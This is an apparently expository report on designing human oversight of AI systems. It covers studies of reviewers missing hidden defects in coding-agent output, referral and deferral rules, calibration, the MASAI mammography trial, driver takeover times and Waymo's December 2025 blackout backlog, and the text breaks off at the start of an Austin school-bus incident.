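People increasingly review finished work from AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

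Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The researchers traced where the other reviews went wrong:

| Stage of review | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

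Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code. Almost nobody skipped the review. The largest loss came from checks that could not have revealed the problem, such as repeating the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds, an error that no test without a refund could reveal. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero.

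Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Organisations will learn more by asking reviewers what they tested than by asking whether they are sure.

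A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came directly after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11, but only six people were in that group, so the evidence is weak. The improvement between rounds was clearer. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but they were better at recognising a defect. Practice, the order of the tasks and suspicion that the study contained traps may have contributed.

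These exercises were short, with nothing at stake, and some participants said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. But advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the hidden defects, and beginners fixed 17%. Beginners can now produce code that they have little chance of reviewing properly.

### Designing the review step

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the output is the most direct way to counter anchoring. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs with 199 people, who had to choose an ingredient to replace to reduce a meal's carbohydrates. Some chose first and then saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately got the suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed many.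 Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more.

Judging a case before seeing the system's output does not remove anchoring. The pathologists had all judged the images alone two weeks earlier, and still moved about halfway towards the AI's output. But judging first does leave a record, so an organisation can require reviewers who change their first judgement to match the system to write down which fact in the case, other than the system's output, changed their mind. Judging first also means that someone has to do the whole task by hand, which removes most of the time saved, so an organisation will usually want to keep it for decisions that it cannot easily reverse.

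Explanations help reviewers less than their popularity suggests. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

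Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without a model's help, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73% of the time. A sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients over 80, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighting should have exposed the bias, because it sometimes marked areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but most of the clinicians did not pick up on this.

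An explanation helps if it makes the answer quicker to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that suggested the exit. On hard mazes, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when an explanation made the suggestion easy to verify. The explanation made no difference when verifying took as much effort as solving the maze. This fits the earlier results, since a clinician cannot tell from a highlighted patch on an X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia. Before paying for an explanation feature, a buyer can ask staff to time a check with and without it.

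A confidence display is useful only if the confidence it shows is justified. About 95% of the outputs that a system marks as 95% certain should be right, and the records of a silent trial are enough to test this. Suppose 1,000 outputs carried a green mark for high confidence and 80 of them were wrong. Reviewers tend to pass green outputs quickly, so those 80 errors would be the most likely to reach patients or claimants, and the display could do more harm than good. The organisation should check the error rate among green outputs before anything else on the screen.

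The most dependable improvement is usually to make the right check quick. For example, when a language model drafts a hospital discharge letter, the screen can show every drug and dose beside the line of the record it came from, so that a doctor can catch a wrong dose in seconds. This helps only with errors of commission, because a drug that the model left out has no line to display. To catch omissions, the screen also needs a list of the patient's current drugs from the pharmacy system, with those missing from the letter at the top. The list must not pass through the model, or it may have the same gap.

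The check should also name a specific risk. "Confirm that the letter mentions every drug stopped during this admission" gives the doctor a definite claim to check, whereas "Review this letter for accuracy" invites the kind of general inspection in which the programmers missed errors. The hospital can base these questions on the errors found in its silent trial and replace them as the errors change. To learn whether the questions work, it needs to test reviewers on seeded cases, because reviewers' own records don't show the errors they miss.

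Finally, somebody has to compare how long a check takes with how much time staff have for it. If a proper check takes three minutes and an office expects each clerk to approve 60 outputs an hour, the clerk can properly check at most 20 of them but will be named as the approver of all 60.

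## Deciding which cases the system handles and which go to staff

A clerk who can properly check only 20 of the 60 outputs that arrive each hour needs a way to choose which 20 to check. An organisation can choose from four basic arrangements and use different ones for different kinds of case.

| Arrangement | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every case, with the system's advice | Errors are grave or hard to undo, and staff have time for each case | As volume grows, staff approve outputs without checking them |
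| The system decides, and a person checks a sample | Errors are cheap and reversible, and there are too many cases to read | The sample reveals a pattern of errors only after they have done harm |
| The system decides easy cases and refers the rest | The system's scores show which cases it is likely to get wrong | Nobody sees an error that the system makes with high confidence |
| No automation | Nobody has shown that another arrangement beats current practice | Existing errors and delays continue |

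*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining levels of oversight according to what is at stake. A benefits office might let the system approve small claims, have a caseworker decide every proposed refusal, and check a random 2% of the approvals. Referring only the harder cases to staff is the most difficult arrangement to set up, because someone has to decide which cases are easy enough for the system to handle.

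### The referral rule

The engineer C. K. Chow derived the basic rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. The machine should decline to answer when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of declining. Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost, but in practice a person then decides the case and may also get it wrong, so the cost of review includes both the reviewer's time and the reviewer's possible errors. Let *p* be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, *h* the chance that the reviewer is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the reviewer's time.

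*expected cost if the system decides = p × C*

*expected cost if a person reviews = c + h × C*

*refer if p > c/C + h*

If a wrong decision costs 100, a review costs 4 and the reviewer errs 3% of the time, referring a case costs 4 + 0.03 × 100 = 7 on average. Leaving the case to the system costs, on average, 100 times the system's chance of error, so the organisation should refer any case in which that chance is above 7%.

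The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim costs 300 and wrongly paying one costs 50, and that reviewers err 3% of the time in either direction. The office should refer a proposed refusal when

*300p > 4 + 0.03 × [300p + 50(1 − p)]*

which works out to a chance of error above about 1.9%. The same calculation for a proposed payment gives about 23%. A single line for both would send too many payments to staff and too few refusals.

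It is hard to weigh a wrongful refusal against ten minutes of a clerk's time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, examined two ways to avoid this comparison. An organisation can set the highest error rate it will accept among automated cases and automate as many as that allows, or it can fix the share of cases it will automate and make the error rate as low as possible. They proved that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which ranks cases by expected loss from error and refers those above a threshold to staff, although the threshold differs.

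The reviewers' 3% error rate has to be measured on the kind of cases they will receive. Referred cases are often hard for people too, and reviewers who see a wrong output tend to move towards it. If they err on 12% of referred cases, a review costs 16, and the line for referring a case rises from 7% to 16%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. On the others, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. Staff receive a case because the system's answer is doubtful, so it makes sense to have them judge the case before they see that answer.

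### When staff cannot review every case above the line

Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases a day, 180 of them are above the 7% line, and staff can review 120. The manager can hire more staff, take on fewer cases, or accept the risk on the other 60. Whichever she picks, she should write it down and have the person responsible for the service agree to it. Otherwise the reviewers will make the choice themselves, by hurrying or letting cases wait.

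If she accepts the risk, staff should review the 120 cases with the highest expected cost. If the remaining 60 have an average error chance of 9%, the system will get 5.4 of them wrong each day. Reviewers would have got 1.8 wrong, so the shortage causes 3.6 extra wrong decisions a day. If staff instead take cases in order of arrival, the 60 they don't reach will be typical of all 180. With an average error chance of 20% across the 180, the system would get 12 of those 60 wrong.

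The line between cases the system handles and cases that go to staff can also move during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that accounts for the delay each referral adds for later cases, so a referral is harder to justify when the queue is long. In simulations based on mathematics and medical exam questions, accounting for this delay helped when reviewers were falling behind and made no difference when they kept up. The simulated reviewers never made mistakes, which makes any rule that relies on them look better than it would with real staff. A moving line also means that identical claims can be treated differently at ten o'clock and at four, which a public office may find hard to defend.

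### When the reported chance of error is wrong

All of this depends on the system's estimates of how likely it is to be wrong. A system is calibrated if each estimate matches how often it is wrong in the cases given that estimate.

Suppose the system reports a 5% chance of error for 300 of the 1,000 daily cases, but the true figure is 15%. All 300 fall below the 7% line, so the system decides them. It gets 45 wrong, whereas the organisation expects 15 and reviewers would have got nine wrong. Each case costs 15 on average, instead of 7 with review, a loss of 2,400 a day. With accurate figures, 480 cases would have been above the line, four times as many as staff can review, so the faulty figures also hide a shortage of reviewers.

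Records from a silent trial can show whether the system's reported error chances are accurate. Staff group the cases by reported error chance, count the errors in each group and use the observed rate in place of the reported one. If 15 of 100 cases in the 5% group are wrong, the Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 23%, which is enough to move the whole group above the cutoff for sending cases to staff. Staff need about 460 cases to estimate a true rate of 5% closely enough to distinguish it from 7%.

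Overconfidence does less damage if it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. An organisation that reviews the 120 highest-ranked cases will then still pick the right ones, even though every reported chance of error is too low. But a system can be calibrated overall and wrong about particular groups. Of 1,000 cases with a reported error chance of 5%, 800 might have a true chance of 3% and 200 a true chance of 13%. The average is 5%, yet all 200 should go to a reviewer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. Its experiments used remote-sensing images that combined data from several sensors.

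A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to generate several answers to the same question and count how many agree. Agreement often correlates with correctness, but a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Calibration is also hard to maintain because only a review shows whether an answer was wrong. As Saketos and colleagues point out, a few lucky results can make one confidence level look safe. The rule then stops referring cases at that level, so staff never review the cases that could reveal the mistake. Their algorithm uses the pessimistic end of each estimate until enough reviews have come in. A simpler protection is to send staff a small random sample of the cases the rule would not refer.

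### Learning when people do better

A 7% cutoff is based on the assumption that reviewers are equally accurate on every type of claim. The table below uses the same costs but different error rates for the system and staff on three invented types of claim.

| Type of claim | System error | Staff error | Cost if system decides | Cost of review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change of address | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 | Refer |
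| Foreign tax documents | 9% | 8% | 9 | 12 | Leave to system |
| Handwritten letters | 20% | 3% | 20 | 7 | Refer |

The 7% line gets the first two types wrong. The second type may need a specialist, since neither the system nor the current staff handle it well.

Learning-to-defer methods train the referral rule on human errors as well as the machine's. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) observe that, if reviews cost nothing, a case should go to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. They train the model on past cases, each with the correct answer and the expert's answer. The model can answer or choose "refer", and training favours "refer" on cases that the expert got right. Because the model learns to answer and to refer together, it can concentrate on the cases that people find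 hard.

The test of the new method used small photographs and a simulated reviewer, whose answers were drawn from labels that online crowdworkers had given the same images. Machine and reviewer together got 96.3% right, compared with 95.1% for an older method that estimated the confidence of each separately and gave the image to whichever had the higher estimate. But the new method sent 48% of the images to the reviewer, against 21% for the older one. A gain of 1.2 percentage points may not justify more than twice the human work, so a buyer should ask for both the accuracy and the share of cases sent to staff.

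Mozannar and Sontag also tested hate speech detection, measuring how much more often innocent tweets in African-American English were flagged than other innocent tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the software alone and 3 points for a simulated reviewer. Combining the two by comparing their confidence widened the gap to 45 points. Their own method did not do significantly better. An organisation therefore has to test the combination for bias, even if it has already tested the software and the staff separately.

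Later versions address practical obstacles. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes methods that limit each reviewer's workload, estimate a new reviewer's strengths from a handful of decisions, or add a referral rule to a finished model, and proposes one that needs no extra training. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) accounts for both workload limits and unequal error costs, and uses a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. Many of these methods need records of how staff decided the same cases, and a rule trained on last year's staff may not suit this year's. For an organisation that buys a finished product, a table of error rates by type of case, drawn from the silent trial, is usually more realistic.

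### Cases unlike the training data

Confidence scores fail badly on unfamiliar cases. A model that chooses between three diagnoses has to divide 100% among those three, even if the patient has a fourth. Its confidence can also rise as a case moves further from anything it has seen. Take a model that learned from blood values between 20 and 60 and calculates

*log-odds of disease = 0.2 × (value − 40)*

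At a value of 40, the probability of disease is 50%, and the case goes to a doctor. At 60, it is 98%. If someone misplaces the decimal point and types 400 instead of 40, the log-odds are 72, and the computed probability is effectively 100%. The referral rule then doesn't send the case to a doctor, even though the correct value would have made it the most uncertain on the list. Calibration on ordinary cases can't prevent this, because it holds only for cases like those in the trial.

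The organisation therefore needs to check the inputs before anyone uses the score. Simple rules catch many problem inputs, such as values outside a plausible range, missing fields, an unknown scanner, a patient younger than any in the training data, or a letter in an untested language. In the kidney trial in Toronto, a rule that accepted only the original image format would have held back every image that the model misread. Software can also measure how far a case is from the training data and refer the most distant ones. These checks don't help with cases that look ordinary but aren't, such as a plausible blood value from the wrong patient. Every check also adds referrals, which count towards the 120 that staff can handle.

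### The MASAI trial

The best-tested referral workflow comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either that routine or screening with AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software labelled the riskiest 1% "10H", and radiologists were instructed to recall women in this group for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to read the images before turning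 on the marks that showed suspicious areas. The 342 examinations that the software failed to process went to two radiologists as usual.

The researchers first checked safety in about 80,000 women, as *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, and found that cancer detection had not declined. The results for the whole trial were better:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
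| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The bottom three rows come from the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet. The trial's main outcome was cancers that appear between screenings, because they include those that screening missed. There were 12% fewer per woman with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% as a reduction, which is more than the trial established. The trial did show that the rate was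 no more than 20% higher with AI, which is what it was designed to test.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Chance may explain part of this mismatch. If it doesn't, most of the extra cancers would either have surfaced after those two years, in which case finding them early is useful, or never have surfaced, in which case treating them is harmful. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are a particular concern for overtreatment. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100.

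Two features of the trial limit what other organisations can learn from it. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial tested when to add a second reader, not whether the system could decide alone. It also tested the scores, the marks and the referral rule together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The researchers told radiologists which examinations were high-risk so that they would look harder at those and raise fewer false alarms on the rest. The radiologists still used their own judgement and recalled only 38.9% of the women the software labelled 10H.

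Whether an examination gets one reader or two also depends on the site and the software version. The supplier had set the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would get a 10, but only 7.2% did. If a tenth had, there would have been about 1,500 more second readings. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 1.7 gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and version 2.1 to 93.5%. MASAI used version 1.7, so a clinic that installs an update has a different referral rule from the one in the trial.

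### Whether a person should review a more accurate system

Some results suggest relying on AI more than MASAI did. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening trial, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. If a system does at least as well as staff, having a person review its decisions may make them worse.

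Whether that happens depends on two rates. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *k* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *v* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. Review reduces errors only if

*e × k > (1 − e) × v*

Suppose a system gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong, and staff review every case and correct half of those errors. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, they fix 100 errors and introduce 98, so 10,000 reviews reduce the total by only two. If they wrongly change 2%, they introduce 196 errors and the total rises by 96.

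The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
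| Same, where AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, where people alone were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In the same experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

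This is a serious argument against routine review of a stronger system, but it tells us little about referral, because in more than 95% of the human–AI systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or hurts.

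Telling people the right answers as they go along may help them work better with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions with this kind of feedback. Where people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, though the interval includes zero. No experiment had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback is also scarce in much critical work. A radiologist may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer, and a caseworker may never hear about a wrongly refused claim that nobody appealed.

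*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides only if they disagree. Across more than 50,000 human choices, this beat giving people the AI's advice with an explanation, except where people were no better than chance. Suppose people err on 10% of yes-or-no cases, the AI errs on 6%, and all errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both wrong in 0.6% of cases and disagree in 14.8%. The second person gets a tenth of those disagreements wrong, or 1.48% of all cases, so the final error rate is about 2.1%. Real errors overlap, so the gain will be smaller, and a person still has to judge every case from scratch.

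A reviewer can have nothing to add when the system already gets right every case the reviewer would. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two groups of physicians on 40 cases. Before the physicians had any help, there were 13 cases that only the model got right and four that everyone got wrong. There was no case that most physicians in either group got right and the model got wrong, so overruling the model on those 40 cases could only have done harm.

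There are good arguments for human review. Written descriptions of rare diseases suit a language model, but a doctor on a ward can see and question the patient. Mozannar and Sontag make a similar point about experts who have information the model lacks. An average error rate also doesn't measure how serious the errors are, so a reviewer who changes some correct outputs may still be worth having if she prevents a fatal error. The law may also require human involvement. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and the EU's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems.

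But a legal duty to involve a person does not make the review effective. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the assumption that putting a human "in the loop" guarantees oversight or better results. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that review can work for a narrow tool with a known error rate but not for a general-purpose model that does the analysis itself. A detective has to read the case file to check a model's summary of it properly, so the summary saves no time. This is not true of every system, since some outputs are much quicker to check than to produce, but it is reasonable to check before buying one whether reviewing its output would take as long as doing the work.

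An organisation can decide much of this using its own data. If a trial shows that staff reviewing routine cases introduce as many errors as they correct, and the errors they introduce are no less serious, their time is better spent on referred cases, random samples and appeals. If the law still requires a person to be involved in every decision, that person needs enough time and authority to disagree with the system.

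## Handing over decisions and control during live operation

A referral rule can pick out the right case and still achieve nothing if the person who should decide it hears too late or is busy with another one. A handoff during live operation needs enough time to act, the relevant information, authority to carry out the decision, a person who is free to make it, and confirmation that each message arrived. If each of these held in 95% of handoffs, independently of the others, all five would hold in only

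*0.95⁵ = 77%*

Real failures are less independent than this, because an emergency that leaves little time often keeps the staff busy as well.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured handoffs most closely in cars. With conditional automation, the driver is allowed to look away from the road, and the car issues a takeover request when it approaches something it can't handle. Takeover time is the time from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the problem.

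Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017) studied non-urgent requests to take back control. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator at 70 mph either monitored the system or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

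Earlier experiments had found shorter times, partly because they put drivers under pressure. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reviews 25 papers in which drivers had an average of 6.4 seconds' warning and took 3.0 seconds to respond. In one study, drivers with 30 seconds' warning took 8.7 seconds on one occasion and 6.8 on another. With 2 seconds' warning they responded faster, in 4.3 seconds, but still too late. In another study, the automation switched off without warning, and drivers needed 10 to 15 seconds to resume control.

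Emergency experiments measure how fast drivers can react when they must, so they are a poor guide for car makers deciding how much time drivers need to take over in ordinary conditions. Eriksson warned that seven seconds' notice in an ordinary handover could make drivers swerve or brake harshly and endanger the cars around them.

Some drivers take much longer than average to resume control of a vehicle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The underlying means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest individuals must have been slower still. Because the distribution usually has a long right tail, allowing only enough time for the average driver leaves a substantial minority with too little.

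A lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long right tail, has a realistic shape for takeover times. In an invented example with a median of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, the mean is 4.8 seconds.

| Time budget | Drivers not yet in control when it ends, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | About 355 |
| 7 seconds | About 175 |
| 10 seconds | About 63 |
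| 15 seconds | About 14 |

Allowing drivers slightly longer than the mean response time would be too short in more than a third of cases. Even after 15 seconds, 14 in 1,000 drivers have not responded, so the car must then respond automatically, for example by slowing down and stopping out of traffic.

Drivers also need time after they take control, because they still have to deal with whatever caused the request:

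*time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer*

In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time budgets left drivers an average of 6 seconds after taking over, more than twice the average takeover time. In their own simulator experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 people had to steer around a collision ahead on a motorway. Those with five to six seconds left after taking over did best. But every takeover request came seven seconds before the obstacle, so these drivers had responded within two seconds and may simply have been more alert. The effect of traffic is clearer, since drivers given the same seven seconds braked harder and came closer to a collision when traffic was denser.

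According to the same paper, Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to take over. The time left to act depends on how quickly they do so, and a driver who takes nine seconds has only one left. Giving drivers much more time would not fully solve this, because they may ignore a very early request as a false alarm.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected road data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with partial automation, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. They excluded takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 of the remaining takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before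 it. When drivers braked, the time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average.

Part of this is unavoidable, since a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, and the study doesn't show that these takeovers were more dangerous than ordinary braking. But an engineer who stops timing when the driver touches the pedal will miss the riskiest moment. The car's collision protection should stay on through the handoff, unlike the Volvo's in the Tempe crash.

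*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recreated two real crashes, one on a sharp curve and one at roadworks, on a test track with two partially automated production cars. Neither car issued a takeover prompt in any run, though some runs produced other warnings. The paper concludes that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. Those figures come from two experienced drivers who knew what the test involved, so designers should not use them for the public.

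The same method applies outside driving, where deadlines are longer. A hospital can log how long staff take to acknowledge an alert and then to begin acting on it, with separate records for nights and weekends. It can then plan for the slowest 5% or 1% of responses instead of the average. It should collect these times during ordinary shifts, because a nurse who expects a drill will answer faster.

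### When everyone asks for help at once

Unlike a driver, who has one car to take over, a remote agent may have to answer questions from dozens. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses such agents. Its cars drive themselves and send an agent a question when their software needs help with a situation.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm before they cross. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. This time a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to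 pull over, and returned them to its depots in waves.

More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 hearing. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of the cars. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including one at the substation.

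City staff who tried to report these problems also had to wait. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and in one case spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The blackout had overloaded both the hotline and the agents who answered the cars.

Waymo points out that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the software could usually handle them, but it doesn't give a success rate. One car may have crossed dozens of signals before it stalled, and Waymo did not say how many crossings needed an agent's confirmation.

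A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog grows. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote agents on duty worldwide at about 70 in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The other inputs here are assumptions. If each agent needs 30 seconds per request, then

*capacity = 70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute*

If 200 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute:

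*backlog after 10 minutes = (200 − 140) × 10 = 600 requests*

*wait for a new request = 600 ÷ 140 = 4.3 minutes*

A car that requests help after ten minutes blocks its lane for more than four minutes, and the next car waits longer. If requests then fell to 100 a minute, the agents would need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog. Real capacity would have been smaller, because the 70 agents cover every city and include a team that handles collisions and emergencies.

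Staffing can look generous on a normal day and still be too low when many requests arrive at once. If 800 cars each send one request an hour, the 70 agents receive about 13 a minute and are idle most of the time. If a blackout makes each car send a request every four minutes, they receive 200 a minute. Averages over past months would not reveal the problem, because the requests had never before come from the same cause at the same moment. A hospital faces the same problem if a laboratory fault raises the risk score of every patient on a ward, as does a benefits office on the day a rule changes.

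An organisation can respond by adding staff, shortening each check or reducing the number of requests. In this example, it would need either 100 agents or 30% fewer requests just to keep up, with nobody in reserve. Waymo chose mainly to reduce requests, with a software update that gives cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This effectively raises the referral threshold, which removes a check as well as a delay. The change is worthwhile if agents almost always told the cars to go ahead. Waymo can check this in its own records by counting how often an agent's answer changed what the car would otherwise have done, and how often that change was right.

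The company also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a system to deal with the most urgent problems first. Its representative, Sam Cooper, said it now keeps a line open for large-scale events. Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, when it would increase capacity or how many remote operators it had for each car, although it had published the worldwide figures two weeks earlier. Without these details, the city can't judge whether the changes would be enough for another blackout.

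Waymo's later record is mixed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide rules on robotaxis at major events in July 2026, after Waymo cars added to gridlock on the Fourth of July. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm that November and then paused the service, but The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that broke down. Taking cars off the road before a predictable emergency is probably the easiest way to keep a queue from being overloaded, though nobody could have forecast the substation fire.

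The blackout also exposed a bad default action. Several driverless car companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that a car which can't reach an agent in time goes into a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In San Francisco, many cars instead stopped where they were. Although one car waiting at a junction for a minute is only a nuisance, hundreds doing so at once can block an ambulance. A default action has to be safe for as long as the wait may last, even when every unit takes it at the same time.

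### The wrong answer to a stopped car in Austin

A quick reply can still be wrong. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

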